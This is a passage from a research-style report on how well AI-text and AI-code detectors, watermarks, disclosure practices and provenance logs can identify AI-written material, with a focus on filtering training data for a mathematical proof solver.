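| Wrote its own version after seeing the original | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| Completed a file that a person began | 22.5% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Edited scattered lines | 32.3% | 31.3% | 0.5% |
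| Filled gaps inside a human file | 9.2% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Average | 48.4% | 47.1% | 0.4% |

Binoculars caught less of the AI code than flagging 1% of all files at random would have. The five other likelihood statistics in the test also caught less than 1% on average. They rely on AI code being more predictable than human code, but most of them ranked the wholly AI-written files as slightly less predictable. Xu and colleagues tried reversing the scores of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, but this did not produce a usable detector either.

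The 48% figure is the unweighted mean of six very different results. It would be much higher for a library of wholly AI-written files and much lower for one in which people paste AI functions into their own files. Among files with mixed authorship, the block version caught 12% when an AI wrote less than a fifth of the lines and 43% when it wrote at least four fifths.

Human code around an AI passage makes the passage harder to detect in two ways. Averaging over the file dilutes the passage's score, and the passage itself gives weaker evidence because a model continuing someone's code tends to copy its names and layout. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of dilution by giving the detector the exact location of the AI passages in the completed and gap-filled files. The chance that it ranked a random AI-involved file above a random human one rose from 66% to 83%. A stricter comparison, against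 the same lines of the human original, gave 76%. A detector that could find the passages would therefore do better, but it would still make many mistakes.

False positives were rare. Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, using thresholds they had set on other data. Its four versions wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files. The rate varied by programming language, with the block version wrongly flagging 0.13% of Python files, 2.2% of C files and 4.3% of files in Dart, a less common language.

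The detector also did much worse on AI code that other researchers had collected. On a benchmark called DroidCollection, the best version caught 14.5% of AI-involved files at a 1% false-positive rate. After training on examples from that benchmark, it caught 94.0%. The detector could therefore recognise this code, but its original training had fitted it to a different collection. On HybridCodeAuthorship, a set of files that people and AI wrote together, the best version caught 19.1%. That benchmark has no training examples, and its typical AI passage is two lines long.

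Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, saw a similar drop with a classifier trained on competition problems, nearly all in Python. It was 99% accurate on similar code. On a test set with new languages and other kinds of programs, it caught 94% of the AI code but wrongly flagged 24% of the human code. A detector built for Python could fail in the same way on a library of Lean proofs.

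*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors designed for prose on AI code and on human-written files from 2008 to 2010, and none did well on both. Some caught most of the AI code but wrongly flagged many of the human files, while others wrongly flagged few human files but missed much of the AI code.

### What happens when the comments go

Programmers use comments, notes in ordinary language that the computer ignores, to explain their choices, apologise for shortcuts and argue with colleagues. A designer who wants a solver to know little about people therefore has good reason to delete them, but comments also provide much of the evidence that an AI wrote a file.

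Xu and colleagues measured this with the token-average version of their detector. The table shows its sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate when it used only some of the tokens.

| Tokens used | AI-involved files caught |
|---|---|
| All | 47.1% |
| All except comments | 21.4% |
| Comments only | 22.9% |
| Code only | 6.4% |

With only code tokens left, the detector missed about 94% of the AI-involved files. The comments alone were more useful for detection than everything else in the file. The experiment removed tokens from the input to an existing detector, so one trained on stripped code might do better.

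A designer can partly avoid the problem by running the detector first and deleting the comments afterwards. This requires the original files, but many ready-made datasets contain only cleaned ones. It also doesn't help with files that never had comments, or files whose human contributor replaced the AI's comments before submitting them.

Deleting comments removes some of the selection signal, such as a preference for a certain style of explanation, but leaves preferences about function length, structure and choice of algorithm. If the designer deletes the comments before running the detector, the detector is unlikely to find the files that carry these remaining preferences.

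Standardising the layout seems less harmful to detection. When Xu and colleagues removed indentation, blank lines and extra spaces, the chance that the detector ranked an AI-involved file above a human one fell only from 84% to 80%. Removing comments lowered that chance by a similar amount, but it also cut sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate by more than half. They did not report that sensitivity for standardised layout, so standardising could weaken detection more than the four-point drop suggests. Showing users every proof in a standard format might therefore make the adopted proofs harder to detect later.

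### Detectors and new models

Nakajima and Mizuno tested how well detectors work on model versions released after the ones they were trained on. They trained classifiers on rewrites by some versions and tried them on rewrites by others, always at a 1% false-positive rate. A classifier trained on the same version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. A classifier trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The other two were GPT-5, where it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, where it caught only 3.8%.

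A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. Detectors failed when vocabulary changed suddenly between versions. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much word frequencies differed between each pair of versions, and detection tended to be lower when the difference was larger (a rank correlation of −0.85). The two versions that detectors missed most often were also the two whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. A developer could make the same comparison with a sample of a new model's output before trusting an old detector.

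Detectors trained on the output of new models can also miss text from older ones. The classifiers trained on output from OpenAI's three newest versions each caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. A journal mostly has to detect output from the latest models, but a public library contains output from every model its contributors have used.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 versions. The first used 23 separate classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did. It caught nearly all the rewrites, including 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's, but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. The second used a single classifier trained on a mixture of all the versions. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts and typically missed 2.8% of a version's rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. When the 23 classifiers shared a stricter threshold, together they had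 about as few false positives as the single one and missed about a sixth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A developer who can collect samples from every relevant model can therefore detect wholly rewritten text fairly well.

Commercial detectors also miss many outputs from some models. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Ren and colleagues found that it flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's outputs, although it was nearly perfect on older models.

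Other studies found less ageing. In *LLMTrace* (2025), newer models were if anything easier to detect, probably because the detector's training data contained more text from similar models. In *WaveDetect* (2026), Binoculars performed about equally well on successive versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On average it ranked AI text above human text 80% to 84% of the time, and this figure varied by at most 8 points within a model family. Likelihood statistics such as Binoculars may well age more slowly because they are not fitted to text from particular models, but slower ageing is of little use if they are too inaccurate to begin with.

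There is little evidence on whether code detectors become less accurate as newer models appear. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) found that two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled almost everything as AI. The test used only 18 programming problems, and its AI solutions came from older generators such as StarCoder and Code Llama, so it does not show that newer models made the detectors obsolete. In Xu and colleagues' test, DetectCodeGPT caught only 0.4% of AI-involved files. A badly set threshold could explain why it flagged nearly everything in one test and nearly nothing in the other.

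Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained an existing estimator of AI use on human abstracts from 2010, then applied it to abstracts from 2020, when hardly any researchers could have used a language model. The estimator attributed 15.1% of the sentences to AI. If a developer's examples of human work all date from before 2022, the detector may misclassify newer human styles as AI and remove too much recent work.

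A solver's developer has two advantages over a journal. The developer has every old version of the solver, which can produce as many training examples as a classifier needs, and can examine the whole library at once. Ren and colleagues propose retraining a detector on the unlabelled texts it has to classify, together with a set of known human or known AI texts. A new model's outputs resemble one another, so they can stand out as a group even when each one looks human by itself. In their experiments, retraining worked well for text from unfamiliar models and for changes in human writing. But the method relies on human and AI text being clearly separable, and files with mixed authorship make the two harder to separate.

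### Formal proofs and edited outputs

A search of arXiv found no test that reports a detector's error rates on proofs in Lean or Isabelle, two widely used proof assistants, though it could have missed one. The search did not separately cover mathematical prose. The results on chemistry and computer science abstracts suggest that detectors would be less accurate on such prose than on essays, but a page of mathematics usually has many more formulas than an abstract.

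The closest study of formal proofs, *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026), compares four AI-generated Lean libraries with three human-written ones, including Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The AI-generated libraries had 0.81 to 3.22 inline claims per theorem, and the human-written ones had 0.21 to 0.64. Inline claims are intermediate facts that a proof establishes within itself instead of taking from a separate lemma. The median proof was also longer in the AI-generated libraries, at 22 to 49 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written ones.

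These differences are too small to identify the author of a single proof. A filter that flagged every theorem with at least one inline claim would catch between 25% and 49% of the theorems in each AI-generated library, but would wrongly flag 10% of those in Mathlib. A filter that required at least five claims would flag fewer than 1% of Mathlib's theorems and nearly a fifth of those in Atlas, the AI-generated library with the most inline claims. A trained classifier that combined many such features would probably do better.

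Some of the difference also comes from the purpose of a proof. Mathlib's contributors keep an archive of one-off proofs, which average 0.89 inline claims per theorem, about as many as proofs in some of the AI-generated libraries. A filter based on this feature would remove many of the archive's proofs. The archive resembled the rest of Mathlib in other ways. For example, its contributors rarely marked results as private, which stops other files from using them, while 14% to 37% of declarations in the AI-generated libraries were private.

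Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when an AI drafted some of it. By that definition, the mathematician's textbook-like proof counts as human once Mathlib accepts it. A detector trained on their two groups would learn to separate unreviewed AI proofs from reviewed proofs, so it would tend to keep AI outputs that people have adopted.

Review makes such proofs harder to recognise. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Mathlib has its own conventions for writing proofs, and that other contributors check each proof before it enters the library. Renaming variables, moving a claim into its own lemma and deleting unnecessary steps removes many of the features that Asher and Pellegrino measured. The accepted proof then usually joins a file that already contains other people's work, and Xu and colleagues' detector did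 worst on such mixed files.

In most of the tests above, an AI rewrites human text or adds to human code, whereas the mathematician edits a proof that an AI wrote. Changing one variable name would probably leave most of the evidence of AI authorship in place. Heavy editing might remove nearly all of it, even though the choice among the four proofs would still affect which argument the library contains.

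People's choices among outputs could also lower a detector's sensitivity. The tests generally use whatever the model produces, while a library receives only the outputs that people liked. Suppose a detector misses 10% of a solver's proofs, and mathematicians are three times as likely to keep those proofs because they look more like human work. The detector would then miss 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the adopted proofs. The factor of three is invented, but researchers could measure the real one by running a detector on the chosen and rejected outputs.

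Even without this effect, a detector would change the mix of AI material in a library. Suppose the library contains 1,000 files that bots wrote and posted without anyone choosing among them, and 1,000 human files into which people have merged AI passages they liked. The block version flags an average of 75% of wholly AI files and 21% of mixed files, so it would remove about 750 of the bot files and 210 of the mixed ones. The share of AI-involved files containing adopted outputs would rise from half to about three quarters.

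## Detectors on real corpora and the signal they leave behind

Public corpora lack labels showing which items an AI wrote, but false positives are still fairly easy to measure on them. Hardly any web page from 2019 contains text from a language model, so nearly every flag on such a page is a mistake. Sensitivity is harder to measure, and researchers have to estimate it on benchmarks and hope the estimate holds for real corpora.

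### Five million web pages

Common Crawl is a free archive of the public web and a main source of training text for language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million of its pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. In each snapshot they ranked websites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it, and divided them into six tiers. They drew 20,000 sites, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and picked pages at random within each site. They then weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its actual frequency. The sample excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and therefore most short posts, as well as anything behind a login, which the archive doesn't contain.

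The team ran a free version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page with some English. They used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 to estimate how often each detector flags human pages, and labelled benchmarks to estimate how often it catches AI text. A statistical model combined these rates with the flags on later pages. It allowed the false-positive rate to vary with the kind of page and each detector's error rates to change once, after 2021.

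By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. That share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. The share also varied widely by type of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
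| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most-linked tier | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier | 27.5% |

The overall figure stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% when the team changed the model's assumptions, except in two versions that fitted the data much worse. The figure for pages without English is less reliable and ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. Only one detector scored those pages, and it caught 36% of the AI text in a benchmark of other languages.

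Small percentages also need some caution, because the model estimated that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages from 2019 contained AI text, depending on the tier, when the true share was close to zero. For .edu and .gov sites, the increase since December 2021 (4.9 and 4.0 points) is therefore a better guide than the estimated share. But a developer who collects lecture notes from university sites would still start with much less AI text than one who downloads the whole English web.

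All these figures cover whole snapshots, including old pages, so a developer who adds only new pages should expect more AI text. Visokay and colleagues cite an estimate of about 35% for English pages that the Internet Archive had newly collected by mid-2025.

### False positives outside the laboratory

The team set the free Pangram model's threshold so that it would flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. Among the pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The mistakes clustered within websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than the writing. Among English-only pages, the error rate was also higher on .com sites (5.2%) than on .edu sites (2.2%).

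Such a filter would do more harm than good on bilingual pages. If the detector catches 72% of the AI text there, as it did on the RAID benchmark, about 60% of the pages it removes would be written by humans.

Pangram 4, the paid version, did far better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free model had flagged in the same sample, so the free model's flags were almost certainly false positives. Pangram 4 also caught about 87% of the AI text in RAID. But it charges by the word, and an average snapshot has about 1.6 billion qualifying pages, so Visokay and colleagues could afford to run it only on samples.

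A cheaper way to reduce false positives would be to remove a page only when two free detectors both flag it. The free Pangram model and Binoculars make nearly independent mistakes on human text. Of 1.77 million older pages with some English, both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so this rule would remove only 0.3% of human pages.

It would also miss most of the AI text. Binoculars caught 73% of the AI text in RAID, but in the most recent snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged. A detector's sensitivity on a benchmark can evidently be a very bad guide to its sensitivity on the web.

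University admissions essays allow a similar check. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants wrote at least five essays each, and those from the first three years had almost no chance to use ChatGPT. The table shows how many essays GPTZero flagged under its strictest label and under its loosest, which also counts mixed authorship and low-confidence results.

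| Year of application | Strictest label | Loosest label |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2022 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 29.4% | 53.7% |

An essay that an applicant generated, edited and submitted is an adopted output. A filter that used the strictest label would remove 29.4% of the 2025 essays, but about a third of those it kept would still contain AI text that the loosest label detects. Switching to the loosest label would remove only about 1% of the human essays, an acceptable loss for a developer who wants to keep selection signals out of training data.

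Formatting caused errors here too. When the team stripped headers, essay questions and stray formatting codes from the files, the detector's label changed for 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Cleaning a page before running the detector may prevent many false positives. On code, cleaning could make the detector less accurate if it also removes the comments.

False positives also add up when a filter judges groups of items. Under the strictest label, GPTZero wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants for at least one essay, several times the rate for single essays. The effect could be severe for code if a developer discards a whole repository whenever the detector flags any of its files. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent mistakes, the developer would lose 63% of purely human repositories with 100 files. The loss would be smaller if mistakes clustered within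 repositories.

### The AI share of mathematics and code

In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) built a detector for AI-written text in mathematics papers on arXiv, a public server where mathematicians usually post their papers before a journal publishes them. They removed a proof or a paragraph from papers written before 2022, gave the rest of the paper to one of 15 language models, and asked it to write the missing part. They then trained the detector on the LaTeX source, the code used to typeset the papers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 94% of the proofs that leading models wrote.

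Pangram 4 caught only 36% of such proofs with its standard settings, although it does well on ordinary web pages. With a threshold that Huang and colleagues chose for mathematical text, it caught 87%. A developer who runs an unadjusted general detector on a solver's training data could miss most of the AI-written proofs.

The team also ran the LaTeX detector on real papers, with an even stricter threshold. They took one proof and one passage of prose at random from each paper in monthly samples since 2018. Among mathematics papers from August 2026, the detector flagged 17.6% of the proofs and 23.1% of the prose. It flagged fewer than 1 in 10,000 passages from 2018, 2019 and 2021, so false positives barely affect these figures, but missed AI passages make them too low. A related version of the detector caught about 80% of AI passages at a similar threshold. If the same holds here, the true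 shares are about 22% of proofs and 29% of prose.

Mathematicians' reports about their own work point in the same direction. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) looked for statements about AI use in all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026. The share that disclosed any use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. In August, about 10% of submissions reported that an AI had helped to construct a proof. These figures are lower bounds, since not everyone discloses AI use. A language model identified the disclosures, and the team had not finished checking its answers by hand.

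AI use varies between fields. Over the whole period, 13.1% of papers in metric geometry and 11.7% in combinatorics disclosed substantive mathematical help from an AI, compared with 2.2% in the analysis of partial differential equations. The AI share of a solver's training data would therefore depend on which fields of mathematics the data covers.

Most of this growth is recent. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) ran Pangram on titles and abstracts, and its estimates imply that an AI wrote about 0.3% of those in mathematics in 2023 and 3% in 2025. The archive as a whole is still mostly human work, but its newest papers contain a good deal of AI text.

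A method that estimates AI use from word frequencies mistakenly attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers in computer science from 2020 to 2022 to AI, so its estimates had to be corrected. Pangram produced no such false positives. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) excluded the detector Sapling from its literature table because Sapling had reported high AI use in papers from before 2022.

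A search of arXiv found no usable estimate of how much code is AI-written, though it could have missed one. Ji and colleagues ran detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025 without knowing who had written what. In active repositories, the share of code that looked AI-written fell over time, while the share of comments that looked AI-written stayed about the same. Programmers were taking up AI tools during those years, so the detectors were probably missing more and more of the newer AI-written code.

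Another approach is to look for marks that AI coding agents leave behind. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, calls many agents silent because they change code under the programmer's own name. The calculation for code below therefore uses an assumed AI share of 50%.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that a corpus has an AI share a, and that a detector has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f. The filter keeps a(1 − s) of the corpus as missed AI items and (1 − a)(1 − f) as human items. The AI share afterwards is

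a′ = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

In a set of 10,000 English-only web pages with an AI share of 32.8%, a detector with a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% would flag 2,362 of the 3,280 AI pages and 302 of the 6,720 human ones. Removing the flagged pages would leave 918 AI pages and 6,418 human pages, reducing the AI share to 12.5%.

The effect on a model follows from the K-choice model. Let λ be the share of the training data that consists of users' picks, and assume that the rest has the same mix of outputs as the old model. After one round of retraining, the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, is

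new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × average among picks

Subtracting the old average gives

gain = λ × (average among picks − old average)

The gain in the first round is therefore proportional to λ. In the earlier example with textbook and automated proofs, the average was 1.86 for the old model and 2.06 for the picks, so the gain is about 0.20 × λ. The share of textbook proofs starts at 0.500 and rises by 0.116 × λ.

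If every AI item counts as a pick, the filter lowers λ from 0.328 to 0.125. The textbook share then rises to 0.514 instead of 0.538, so the filter prevents 62% of the first-round shift. If every later training set has the same AI share, the textbook share eventually settles at about 0.517 with the filter and 0.556 without it.

The table repeats the calculation for other corpora and detectors. The row for code uses the average sensitivity of Xu and colleagues' detector, which caught 48% of AI-involved files at a false-positive rate of 1%.

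| Corpus and detector | AI share before | Sensitivity | AI share after | Textbook share, unfiltered | Textbook share, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages, free Pangram | 32.8% | 72% | 12.5% | 0.538 | 0.514 |
| English web pages, Pangram 4 | 32.8% | 87% | 6.0% | 0.538 | 0.507 |
| New arXiv proofs, LaTeX detector | 22% | 80% | 5.3% | 0.525 | 0.506 |
| New arXiv proofs, Pangram 4 with standard settings | 22% | 36% | 15% | 0.525 | 0.518 |
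| Code files, Xu and colleagues' detector | 50% (assumed) | 48% | 34% | 0.558 | 0.540 |

A detector made for mathematical papers would remove most of the AI-written proofs and almost none of the human ones. Filtering works much less well on code, where it would prevent less than a third of the shift. If someone had already deleted the comments, the detector's sensitivity would drop to about 6%, and filtering would only reduce the AI share from 50% to 49%.

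Sensitivity is the least certain number in these calculations. The 72% for web pages comes from RAID alone, where most of the AI text is from 2023-era models. On other English benchmarks, the free Pangram model caught from 66% to 100% of AI-involved text. Filtering at those rates would leave an AI share of 15% to zero.

The 72% and the 32.8% are also not quite consistent. The statistical model behind the 32.8% implies that the detector catches roughly 93% of AI text on recent English pages, in which case AI text would make up only 3.5% of what remains after filtering. If the detector catches only 72%, the web contains more AI text than the 32.8% estimate implies, and AI text would make up more than 12.5% of what remains.

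Filtering helps with stability. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how far a model can drift, but it applies only if picks make up less than 1/K of the training data. An AI share of 32.8% meets this condition only when K is at most 3, while a share of 12.5% meets it for K up to 7. However, the picks that the filter misses still end up in the reference data, which is supposed to be fixed.

Filtering also doesn't hide the preference in a large corpus. The evidence each item provides about users' taste is roughly proportional to λ², so a thousand pure picks provide as much evidence as about 9,400 items from the unfiltered corpus or 64,000 from the filtered one. Public datasets often have millions of items. A model trained on the filtered data would write only slightly more textbook proofs than before, but that small shift would still be a reliable sign of what users like.

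### Which outputs escape

These calculations assume that the detector misses AI items at random. But some AI items are raw output that a bot posted unread, and others are outputs that a person chose and edited. If a detector misses the edited ones more often, the AI text that remains after filtering will carry more human judgement per item. This is an inference, since no study has compared a detector's miss rates on outputs that people chose and unselected outputs from the same model.

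Suppose half of the AI pages in the English corpus are raw and half are edited, and the detector catches 94% of the raw pages and 50% of the edited ones. Its average sensitivity is still 72%, and the AI share falls from 32.8% to 12.5% as before. But the edited pages' share of the corpus falls only from 16.4% to 11.2%. If only the edited pages carry a selection signal, the filter prevents about a third of the first-round shift instead of 62%.

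A filter can even increase the share of adopted outputs in a corpus. When it removes a fraction q of the whole corpus, that share falls only if the detector catches more than a fraction q of the adopted outputs. In the code example, the filter removes 24.5% of all files, but Xu and colleagues' detector caught only 9.2% of the human files in which an AI had filled gaps. Filtering would therefore raise these files' share of the corpus by about a fifth, for example from 10% to 12%. Fewer of them would remain, but a model learns from proportions, so for this kind of file the developer would have been better off without the filter.

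There is some evidence that detectors' misses are not random. In RAID, 13% of the AI texts went undetected by both the free Pangram model and Binoculars, whereas independent misses would have given about 8%. Some AI text is evidently hard for quite different detectors to catch. Human editing cannot be the reason, because RAID contains unedited output.

Huang and colleagues tested passages that a person wrote and an AI then polished. Their LaTeX detector classified 44% of the polished proofs as human, compared with 21% of proofs written entirely by AI. For prose, the corresponding figures were 19% and 18%. Most laboratory tests, including this one, have an AI edit human work rather than a person edit AI work.

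Other results suggest that detectors sometimes catch edited outputs. Visokay and colleagues also tested their detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current language models. In the typical text, the model had produced 77% of the words or word parts. The free Pangram model flagged 94% of these texts, compared with 72% in RAID, while Binoculars flagged only 34%, compared with 73% in RAID. The two collections differ in subject and in the age of the models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of editing. But the results suggest that the choice of detector matters a lot, and that a developer worried about adopted outputs should prefer one like Pangram.

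People could also help AI outputs escape detection without editing them, by choosing which ones to keep. Mathematicians mostly keep correct proofs, and a detector that relied on mistakes would tend to miss those. Huang and colleagues had a language model grade AI-written proofs and found that their detectors caught the correct ones nearly as often as the incorrect ones, within a few percentage points. Selecting for correctness should therefore do little to hide a proof. Selecting for style is a bigger worry, because these detectors respond to style.

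## Provenance records and what they fail to record

Unlike a detector, a provenance record doesn't depend on the style of a text. A solver's developer could use five kinds.

| Record | Who creates it | What removes it | What its absence proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in word choice | The AI provider's software, as it generates text | Rewriting, translating, cutting into short pieces | Nothing, since many models add none |
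| Signed metadata | The provider's software, when it saves a file | Copying the text out of the file | Nothing |
| Commit trailer | A coding agent or the contributor | Deleting one line, or downloading files without their history | Nothing, since some projects forbid trailers |
| Disclosure statement | The author | Leaving it out, or extracting only the proofs from a paper | Very little |
| Developer's log | The developer's own servers | Deleting old entries; edits to the public copy can also prevent a match | That this model did not produce this exact text, if the log is complete |

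### Marks in text, files and commits

The 2011 translation watermark worked by choosing among whole candidate translations. Newer watermarks usually work token by token. The software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the key can later count the green tokens. In an unmarked text of n tokens, about n/2 are green, with a standard deviation of (√n)/2.

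Suppose a watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 65%. A 200-token text would then have about 130 green tokens instead of 100. A filter that flags texts with at least 117 green tokens would catch 98% of marked texts and wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones. If a person replaced half the tokens in each marked text, the filter would catch only about 41% of them. At the same false-positive rate, a filter would catch only 31% of unedited marked texts with 40 tokens. Many AI-written Lean proofs are about that short, going by Asher and Pellegrino's medians. Proofs also leave less room for a watermark, because the syntax often allows only one next token.

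Signed metadata is a statement attached to a file, such as which model made it and when, with a cryptographic signature that stops matching if anyone alters the file. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of the file's origin. But when the mathematician copies the fourth proof from a chat window into a Lean file, the metadata is not copied with it.

Programmers save each change to a repository as a commit, with a short message that can end in lines called trailers. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes projects that ask contributors who used an AI to add a trailer beginning "Co-Authored-By" or "Assisted-By". The trailer covers the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the AI wrote. One project, picoclaw, asks for more detail by having contributors choose between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written.

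Other projects ask for less disclosure. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of popular open-source projects, found that 46.6% gave no guidance on disclosure. FreeCAD asks for it in two places, while the widely used Python library Requests accepts AI-assisted code but tells contributors to remove any AI co-author line. A developer therefore can't treat a missing co-author line in Requests as a sign that a human wrote the code.

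### What the law requires

In the EU, the AI Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet them. Under the code, free-form text of more than 200 tokens should carry a watermark, according to the law firm Freshfields. Most other content needs more than one kind of mark, but free-form text needs only one because it can't carry metadata. The code also includes a caveat that text watermarks may be less reliable, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

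Most short proofs would fall below the 200-token limit. It is also unclear how far the rules apply to programs, because the Commission's overview, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, lists audio, images, video and text but has no separate category for code.

Publishers have a separate duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act waives this duty if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Few proofs would count as such text, but the waiver shows how labelling laws can miss the AI text that most worries a solver's developer, which is text that somebody has checked and liked. Legislators worry most about AI text that nobody has checked.

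China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible label on AI-generated text and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request, but must then keep a log for at least six months. These rules should make provenance records more common, but the metadata label disappears when someone pastes a proof into a plain text file.

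### Disclosure compared with measured use

The clearest comparison between disclosed and detected AI use comes from American newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram classified about 5% as AI-generated and 4% as mixed, or 9.1% in total. The team then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed any AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it.

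False positives can explain little of this gap, because Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) from before December 2022. If the 200 articles are typical, a filter that relied on disclosure would catch 3.5% of the AI-involved articles and reduce their share from 9.1% to 8.8%.

Even honest authors may not know enough to disclose AI use correctly. In one article that Pangram classified as human, Russell and colleagues found a quotation that looked AI-generated, and the reporter had probably received it that way. A mathematician who takes a lemma from a colleague's notes might also not know whether an AI produced it.

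Disclosure is also rare in open-source code. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked for it in commits and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). In 2026, contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests in the median quantum-computing project studied and 4.56% in the median mainstream scientific Python project studied. All eight mainstream projects asked for disclosure, compared with three of the eleven quantum ones, so part of the difference is probably due to the rules rather than to how much people used AI.

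Nobody measured actual AI use in those projects. If half of the pull requests involved AI, as the earlier calculation for code assumed, and 4.56% of all pull requests disclosed it, disclosures would identify only about 9% of the AI-assisted pull requests. Removing those would reduce the AI share from 50% to 47.6%. One person can also distort the figures, as in a project where half of the commits from 2026 carried a disclosure but a single maintainer had written 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

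Filtering by provenance also depends on how people word their disclosures. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 and found that developers often mentioned AI tools but rarely stated that an AI had written part of the code. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) looked for AI co-author trailers in the repositories of three cohorts of students on a prototyping course and found none, although some students mentioned AI tools in their project descriptions. A filter that searches only for trailers would miss these mentions.

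Mathematicians appear to disclose more. For August 2026, Jin and colleagues found disclosures of AI help with a proof in about 10% of new mathematics papers, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that an AI wrote about 22% of proofs. Huang's team sampled one proof per paper, so at least 22% of papers with proofs should contain an AI-written one, and at most about 45% of those papers would have disclosed it. The comparison is rough because when a person finds a proof and an AI writes it up, the author may disclose only help with writing.

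There seems to be no similar audit of a formal proof library, but individual entries can disclose AI contributions openly. For example, the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, includes *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), whose abstract credits Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. A person can easily understand this credit, but a filter would have to find it in ordinary prose, and couldn't if the dataset kept only the formal code.

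### Matching a library against the developer's own logs

A developer can log its own solver's outputs without anyone's cooperation. Before training the next version, the developer can search the public library for text from that log.

The simplest method looks for long exact matches, but it fails if the mathematician renames a variable. A better method removes spacing and comments, divides each proof into overlapping windows of, say, eight tokens, and compares the windows with the log. A 40-token proof has 33 windows. Changing one token affects at most eight of them, so at least nine still match after three changes. But if the mathematician changes every fifth token, no window matches.

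Formal proofs allow a stricter comparison. The proof assistant translates each proof into an internal form in which the names of local variables don't matter, and the developer can compare those forms instead of the text. This would catch the renamed variable in the example, but not a proof that the mathematician had restructured, for instance by moving a claim into its own lemma.

Matching loosely enough to catch paraphrases creates false positives. People who prove the same lemma independently often use the same steps, and any large log will contain the obvious one-line proofs of thousands of simple facts. The developer must therefore ignore very short matches or lose many human proofs.

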